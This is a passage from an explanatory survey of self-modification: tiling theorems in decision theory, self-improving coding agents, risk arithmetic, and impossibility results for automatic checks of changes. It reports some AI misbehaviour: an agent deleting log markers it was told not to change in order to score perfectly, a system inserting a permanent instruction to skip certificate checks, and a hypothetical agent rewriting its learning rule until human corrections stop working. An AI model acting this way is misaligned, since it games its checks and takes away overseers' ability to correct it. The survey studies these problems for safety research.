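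One version, UDT 1.1, chooses an entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues easily show that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Any such policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modifying, and so earns the same rewards. But this agent settles every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

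The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. An agent that fails in this way would want to change itself, so a tiling theorem has to rule this failure out.

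Demski and colleagues first show that an agent trusts its decisions by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions looks at least as good individually. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent's trust comes only from the assumption that it thinks its decisions are good. In their main theorem, which uses five assumptions, the agent reasons about how it decides.

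| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification fixes exactly one other decision and can't force a further modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a choice is worth the same as only pretending to force it and then making that choice anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "the choice that belongs to the best combination, whatever it is" as from the best specific combination |
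| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the choice which looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will make whichever choice looks best, though it needn't know which one that is |

The conclusion is that for every self-modifying action *m*,

E(*u* | the agent takes *m*) ≤ the highest E(*u* | the agent takes *a*) over all ordinary actions *a*,

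where *u* is the agent's utility.

Suppose the furnace controller chooses coal or gas at noon and a low or high setting at one o'clock. The combinations have these values:

| | Low at one o'clock | High at one o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| **Coal at noon** | 6 | 4 |
| **Gas at noon** | 5 | 8 |

At noon the controller could also choose coal and rewire itself so that it had to choose the low setting later. The proof shows why it wouldn't prefer this.

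1. Coal with the rewiring is worth 6, the same as coal followed by a free choice of the low setting, by fairness.
2. That is no more than the value of the best combination, gas and high, which is 8.
3. Gas followed by "the setting that belongs to the best combination" is worth at least 8, by faith in joint argmax.
4. That setting is also the one that will look best at one o'clock, by action coordination.
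5. The controller will choose whichever setting looks best, by its knowledge of its own procedure. So gas alone is worth at least 8, and rewiring is no better.

At noon the controller relies on a general fact about how it decides, as the Vingean principle requires, and doesn't need to predict that it will choose the high setting.

### Where the theorem assumes omniscience

At step 3, however, the controller has to know how good its later choice will be. Suppose finding the best setting takes a long calculation that the controller may not finish in time, so at noon it values "gas, then the best setting" at only 5.5. Rewiring is worth 6, so the controller rewires itself. The values in the table haven't changed, and the other assumptions can still hold. The only difference is that the controller isn't sure a calculation will give the right answer.

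Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own expected values. They point to the 2013 work on self-referential probability as a way to do this without contradiction, but no computer could carry out that method.

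Under the theorem, the agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself, but it may be indifferent. It then needs a way to break ties, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will leave itself unchanged. The theorem also covers only modifications that change one decision and are certain to work. Demski and colleagues think they could relax the one-decision limit considerably, but they expect some limit on permanent changes to remain. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because most of the consequences are always still to come.

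The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches. It appeared in a collection of nine workshop papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers say they were satisfied with the overall quality, but they assigned reviews at random among the people who had submitted work, so reviewers often judged papers outside their expertise.

### Why a logical inductor can't simply take over

A natural next step would be to give the UDT agent a logical inductor's prices in place of coherent probabilities. But UDT acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. An agent that kept every commitment it would have made on day 1 would be acting on beliefs it formed before doing any thinking.

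Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a variation on the coin game. The coin may now be biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Whether it should use them depends on the predictor:

- If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after these same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should pay only if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11.
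- If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see and pay.

An agent should treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, and use them unless it has a good reason to ignore them. But it isn't obvious what counts as an observation when the agent learns something only by thinking.

Eisenstat proposed treating each day's complete list of prices as an observation. A statement that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far too large for a logical inductor to price meaningfully today. His construction sets prices for such statements so that today's price of any ordinary sentence is the probability-weighted average of its possible prices tomorrow. His conditions still allow an absurd solution in which the agent is certain that no price will change tomorrow. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions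 would make a more realistic tiling theorem possible, but they don't prove one.

### Actions that might disrupt the agent

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), changes how the theory represents self-modification. *Understanding Trust* puts self-modifying actions in a separate category, where they never fail and their effects are known. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation.

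This seems closer to how a physical agent would come to harm. A furnace controller that chooses full power may accidentally overheat its own circuits, and an attempt to rewrite itself may fail. The older theory would have to classify choosing full power as either an ordinary action or a modification that was certain to work. With probabilities, the controller can assign full power, say, a 2% chance of damaging its later decisions and weigh that risk against the extra heat. Demski considers the new paper an incremental improvement. The change concerns what actions do to the agent, so it doesn't by itself let the agent judge how good its later choices will be if nothing disturbs them.

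### An attempt to remove omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed manuscript written no earlier than September 2025, claims to remove the assumption. It first lets faith in joint argmax fail by ε. The other steps of the proof don't magnify the error, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the furnace example, the controller undervalues its later choice by 2.5, and rewiring looks better by 0.5, which is within the bound.

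The manuscript then argues that an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly can learn to make this error small. It uses a type of agent from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) by Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. This agent considers competing hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a predicted reward. It tests hypotheses that predict more reward than it expects to get, and rejects those whose actual rewards keep falling short of the prediction. According to the manuscript, the agent's average loss from not choosing the best combination tends to zero. The manuscript makes similar claims about errors in the other steps of the proof.

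An average error can tend to zero while large errors continue forever. Suppose the agent makes an error of size 1 only on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Its average error is 0.01 after 10,000 turns and 0.001 after a million, but by then it has made 1,000 errors. On each turn with an error, the agent could strictly prefer to modify itself. That may not matter much if a modification affects only one decision, as the manuscript assumes, but a low average would provide little assurance if a single bad modification could permanently replace the agent.

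All versions of the result assume that a modification fixes only one decision, that the environment is fair, and that the agent and its modified self share one set of prices. On statements relevant to the decision, those prices must contain no pattern that a trader could exploit, and the agent's estimates must track the rewards it receives. The manuscript then offers three ways to complete the proof:

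- *Independence.* What the agent does at one decision must tell it nothing about what it does at the other. One ordinary action must also be the best whatever happens at the other decision.
- *Domination.* The two decisions may be related, but the action the agent actually takes must be at least as good as any other ordinary action, whatever happens at the other decision.
- *Exploration.* The agent commits itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The average reward from each combination must stay the same over time.

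The furnace example satisfies neither independence nor domination, because coal is better with the low setting and gas with the high one. Both routes also assume that the action with the highest true value isn't a self-modification, which is very close to what the theorem is supposed to show. The proof mainly adds that the agent's estimates will come to reflect this on average.

Exploration doesn't need that assumption, and it would work for the furnace controller if it faced the same choice every day. It also avoids the conflict in Appel's proof, because rare experiments hardly affect an average. The manuscript points out that the agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, since under the fairness assumption a harmless imitation has the same value. But ordinary actions can be irreversible too. If one combination would melt the furnace, an agent committed to trying everything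 will eventually melt it. An agent that makes the decision only once can't use exploration either.

According to the manuscript, its approach completely removes the need for omniscience in environments where independence holds, but nobody has checked the proofs. Even if they are correct, the agent needs repeated experience of the same decision instead of knowledge of the answer, and a parent about to build its first successor doesn't have that experience.

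Another obstacle is the assumption that the parent and its successor have the same prices. A successor that is a separate program would have its own, and the manuscript does not resolve that case. It suggests that the parent might pass on the structure of its decision problem and a commitment to reason well about it, instead of a prediction of what the successor will do.

Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to his profile (*Abram Demski*) from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. He is working on a related question, using a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI. He wants to know when the first should trust the second.

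## Self-modification accepted on tests or with proofs attached

An agent that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, makes a change only when it has proved that the change would raise its expected utility. A proof searcher inside the machine looks for such proofs while the machine does its ordinary work. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the Gödel machine as the standard design of this kind.

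The Gödel machine can change any part of itself, including its proof searcher. If the argument for adopting a new searcher depends on the truth of whatever that searcher will prove, the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with tests. It starts with one coding agent built around a language model that stays fixed. At each step the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies tasks it failed and rewrites its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, but weaker ones stay in the archive because their descendants may be better. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7%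 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

The researchers also used the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. A detection program searched the agents' logs for special markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions several later systems that look at more than the failures that prompted a change. Self-Harness keeps a change only if the total score rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and falls on neither. HarnessX checks for new failures on tasks the agent used to solve. MOSS asks the user for approval and can restore the old version if the new one fails basic checks.

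A test suite can also introduce a fault that later versions of an agent inherit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure. Some of the test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

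### How risk adds up

Suppose a furnace controller replaces itself every day, and each version has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of getting through 1,000 days without a disaster is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To hold the total risk to 1%, each version's risk must be about 1 in 100,000.

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Each version would therefore need about 300,000 simulated days without a disaster, or 300 million for all 1,000 versions. Even then, a few bad versions could have passed by luck. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 versions at once, each would need about 990,000 such days, if the allowed error is divided equally among them.

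The total risk can be much lower when errors share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the furnace's temperature sensor is faulty. If it is, every version has a 10% chance of disaster on its day, and otherwise there is no risk. Each version's risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of 1,000 safe days is now about 99%. However the errors are related, if each of 1,000 versions has a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk is at most 1%.

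Shared causes of error weaken the evidence from tests more. If the simulator has the wrong value for the heat that the fuel gives off, all 300,000 simulated days contain the same mistake. If the tests are slight variations on 100 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. Passing 100 independent tests would only support the claim that the failure rate is below 3%.

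*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an extreme example of failure on untested inputs. Version *t* of a program behaves correctly on inputs 0 to *t* and incorrectly on all larger ones, and the tests for version *t* cover exactly inputs 0 to *t*. Every version therefore passes all its tests and fails on the next input. Random tests from a much wider range would expose these programs quickly. But if a program failed on only one input in a billion, 300,000 random tests would have a 0.03% chance of finding a failure.

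A change may also do harm that no test of present behaviour would show. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. It gradually changes its learning rule until corrections have almost no effect. People can then no longer repair it, though its performance may hardly change. Wang and colleagues propose testing after each change how much a fixed amount of correction still affects the agent.

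### How much confidence does each change need?

In an online discussion of MIRI's work on tiling, two researchers disagreed about whether anything short of proof could make long sequences of self-modifications safe. The one who favoured proof imagined a computer emulation of the other's brain trying to become superintelligent without changing its values. The emulation would make billions of mostly small changes to itself, checking each one with careful human reasoning. The researcher who favoured proof expected it to end up with different values, stop working, or give up long before a billion changes because it realised it couldn't be confident enough. Formal proof was the only method this researcher knew of that could provide enough confidence for most of the changes.

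For simple testing, the arithmetic supports this view. With a billion changes and a total risk of 1%, each change can have a risk of only 1 in 100 billion. Supporting that figure would take about 300 billion tests per change.

The critic didn't accept that the emulation captured their disagreement. The critic mainly objected that the argument for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that concrete experience of checking programs suggested the opposite. The critic had also argued elsewhere that running many independent trials is not the best way to verify something probabilistically. The reply was that the better methods offered no obvious way to check an AI's distant descendant running on vastly more hardware.

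The required confidence also depends on whether a bad change can be undone, which neither of them discussed. If the furnace controller keeps its old versions and detects faults before they do lasting damage, it can accept a 0.1% risk per change and revert when necessary. It needs much more confidence in changes to the parts that detect faults or restore old versions.

### A program that does the opposite

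Two papers from 2026 prove limits on automatic checks of self-modification. In October, Moser and colleagues considered a gate, which is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate should accept program *q* as a replacement for program *p* exactly when *q* scores higher than *p*. They prove that no gate does this correctly for every pair of programs.

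Suppose such a gate exists, and let *p* be a program that outputs 0. One can then write a program *q* that contains the gate's code and, by quining, has access to its own. Program *q* runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, and does the opposite of what the answer calls for:

- If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. It is no better than *p*, so the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement.
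- If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. It is better than *p*, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof also shows, for any given gate, how to build a program that defeats it. They apply the same idea to a task that looks easier, in which a searcher receives the code of a program that generates proposals and has to find just one improvement, if any exists. The generator can propose *q* followed by endless copies of *p*, where *q* outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher doesn't. The searcher fails either way, because *q* is an improvement only if the searcher doesn't pick it.

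Letting the gate decide randomly doesn't help. If it always stops and has an error rate of at most one third on every pair, one can calculate its exact chance of accepting each proposal. A deterministic gate that accepts whenever that chance is at least one half would then always be right, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists.

The theorem rules out only a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. A gate can still avoid every bad change by rejecting everything, or catch every improvement by accepting everything. A Gödel machine with sound axioms also never accepts a bad change in this model, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate relying on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. Their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human.

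### Gates with a time limit

The trick with *q* fails if the gate runs each program for a limited number of steps and gives a score of 0 to any that haven't finished. To do the opposite of the gate's answer, *q* would have to run the gate. The gate takes longer than the limit, because it has to run other programs right up to the limit, so *q* would run out of time.

Moser and colleagues prove that a searcher can find an improvement whenever there is one by trying every proposal, provided there are limits on the running time of each program, the number of proposals, and the time spent generating each proposal. They have checked this theorem and the two main impossibility theorems in Lean.

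However, the guarantee covers only the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs whose score keeps rising while the number of tasks they can solve falls. With 100 tasks, it goes like this:

| Updates so far | Solved within the time limit | Solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each update speeds up one slow solution and breaks another. The gate detects only the speedup, because the broken solution had already missed the time limit. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate. If late answers are worthless, as they might be when controlling a furnace, the updates are real improvements. If late answers matter, occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss. Pu and colleagues cite a similar case, a 2026 study in which acceptance scores rose while an outside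 measure of correctness fell.

### Will a safe program stay safe?

Gumbau Mezquita's paper, from June, concerns a rule that turns any program into its next version. Safety can be any property that depends only on what a program does. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Two programs that behave alike have next versions that behave alike.
- A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its next version.
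- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version have the same safety status (safe or unsafe). The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

The theorem doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after its next change. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an output on every input, and its next version gives no output on any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe next version, so anyone who knows that the present program is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The question is undecidable only because one may not know whether the present program is safe.

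The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and its next version does on each input n what the program does on n + 1. The next version is then safe if the program outputs 1 on input 1, which we can't infer from its output on input 0.

Another theorem in the paper covers any verifier that checks a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approves the program if it behaves correctly on all of them. For every such verifier, there is a series of programs that passes every check but is never safe. The proof relies on knowing the inputs in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover tests chosen at random after the program is finished. It also doesn't cover verifiers that read the code or check a proof.

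Gumbau Mezquita argues against using one AI to supervise another, on the grounds that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor. But a proof checker can be a small, fixed program that checks proofs about programs far more complicated than itself.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a single fixed system with finitely many states by examining every state, although this may take an impractical amount of computation. No algorithm can do it for all finite systems at once.

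### From all programs to one agent

Although no checker works for all programs, for any single program and yes-or-no question there is a checker that gives the correct answer. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be correct, but in practice it is hard to know which.

The critic in the online discussion pointed out that a self-modifying agent also has the advantage of choosing which changes to consider, so it can stick to those it knows how to check. The other researcher agreed that undecidability doesn't make program analysis useless, and said the work on the Löbian obstacle had never been an attempt to get around undecidability.

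The impossibility proofs are more relevant when whatever proposes the changes can learn what the gate accepts, even if, unlike *q*, it contains no copy of the gate. The agent that deleted the markers from its logs only needed to know what the detection program searched for.

### What statistics can guarantee

In September 2026, Cai and colleagues released a theory of agents that change their prompts, code and tools but keep the same language model. A change may fix some failures and break things that used to work, so the theory measures the two effects separately.

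Suppose the agent fails 30% of its users' tasks, and each task has a reward between 0 and 1. A change improves results on the failed tasks enough to raise the overall average reward by 0.06, before any effect on the other tasks. On the other 70%, the average reward changes by at most 0.05, which can lower the overall average by at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The overall gain is therefore at least 0.025.

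The agent can only estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues' rule therefore subtracts a margin of error from the gain and adds margins to the possible loss. If the error is up to 0.01 for the gain, 0.01 for the change on handled tasks and 0.02 for the failure rate, the guaranteed gain becomes

0.06 − 0.01 − (0.7 + 0.02) × (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.007.

This is still above zero, so the rule accepts the change.

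Each decision has some probability of accepting a change whose true gain is smaller than the calculated minimum. The chance of this happening anywhere in the sequence is at most the sum of these probabilities, even if the decisions aren't independent. With 1,000 decisions and an error probability of 1 in 100,000 for each, the total improvement has at least a 99% chance of reaching the sum of the calculated minimums.

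The main theorem assumes that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the users' tasks, and that this distribution doesn't shift when the agent changes. The agent also needs fresh data about its own performance after every accepted change. The reward has to measure what people care about. If the reward can be wrong by up to 0.01 on any result, the guaranteed gain from a change falls by 0.02, which is more than the 0.007 gain in the example.

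The guarantee is about averages, so the theory can show that a furnace controller is getting better overall but can't rule out a rare disaster. An average change of 0.05 on the tasks that the agent already handles is compatible with complete failure on 5% of them, as long as the gains elsewhere are large enough. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a task that ends with a melted furnace counts no more than any other task with a reward of 0.

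The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0 on 5% of tasks and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.95. If the permitted change on handled tasks is 0.05 and the combined error is 0.01, the rule can't accept any more changes once the average reaches about 0.94. A second rule, which measures how much each change actually loses on handled tasks, can accept changes past that point. But any rule may need more tests to confirm gains as the remaining gains get smaller.

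Cai and colleagues tried strict validation on a set of data science programming problems. Their agent made 288 attempts at a change, and two passed the validation tests. In later, more extensive tests, about a third of the attempts appeared to meet the target, though with wide margins of error. These tests confirmed an average gain of at least 0.055 for one change that had been rejected because 48 validation tasks weren't enough to establish the improvement.

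### Changes that carry proofs

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, Amin (2026) argues for requiring a proof with every change. Programs that could modify their own interpreters (the programs that run them) existed by the 1980s, but they were very hard to reason about. Amin thinks the idea is now practical because proof-checking software works on a large scale and language models can propose changes together with proofs.

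In Amin's example, a program can change how its interpreter applies functions. The gate requires a proof, checked in Lean, that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one, which roughly means that whatever worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change makes the interpreter treat a number at the start of an expression as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists.

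A program can also change the gate's requirements, but only if another gate one level up approves the change. This resembles the chain of theories for successors, in which each theory justifies trust in a weaker one. Amin lists the logic of such repeated self-modification among the open questions.

Amin's gate requires much less than the Gödel machine does. A proof that old programs still give the same results needs no premises about the outside world, whereas a proof that a change is beneficial usually does. But the gate doesn't establish whether a change is useful, and it would reject a fix for a mistake in the old interpreter, since the fix would alter an existing result. An agent could use proofs for the properties it must never lose and tests for everything else, though the tests would have all the weaknesses already described.

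Someone also has to find the proofs. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, an agent under such a rule can't make a safe change whose proof is too long for the checker to accept. While the checker works, the agent either loses time waiting or runs unchecked code.

### Code written to be checked

Finding proofs is easier if programmers, or the agent itself, write the code with the checker in mind. The critic in the online discussion suggested dividing all possible situations into a finite number of groups and working out which groups could lead to which. The checker can then ignore the details within each group and follow the possible paths between groups.

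Suppose engineers know that the furnace heats up by at most 40 degrees a minute and always cools when the fuel is off. The controller makes a decision every minute, and its last instruction turns off the fuel if the temperature is above 850 degrees. The furnace can reach at most 890 degrees before the next decision if it is at 850 or below, and it cools if it is above 850. So it never exceeds 900 degrees if it starts below that, whatever the rest of the code does. A checker only has to confirm that the last instruction is still there and that nothing can bypass it.

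This safety restricts the controller, which can never keep the furnace at 880 degrees, even if a cleverer program could do so safely. Because the checker groups situations, it must also treat anything that could happen in one situation as possible throughout its group, so it will reject some safe programs. In program games the restriction can help a program, because FairBot cooperates with opponents whose cooperation it can prove.

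The critic thought these costs were acceptable, since such techniques had worked well on fairly complex systems. The other researcher replied that the techniques depend on following what a particular program does, which the designers of a first AI can't do for its millionth successor. The designers would need a general argument about successors, which leads back to the Löbian obstacle.

The furnace's last instruction partly avoids this problem, because any successor can keep it and any checker can confirm that the successor has done so. But the instruction protects the furnace only while every successor acts through that controller. If a successor could build a robot that opened the fuel valve directly, the furnace could overheat even with the instruction still in the code.
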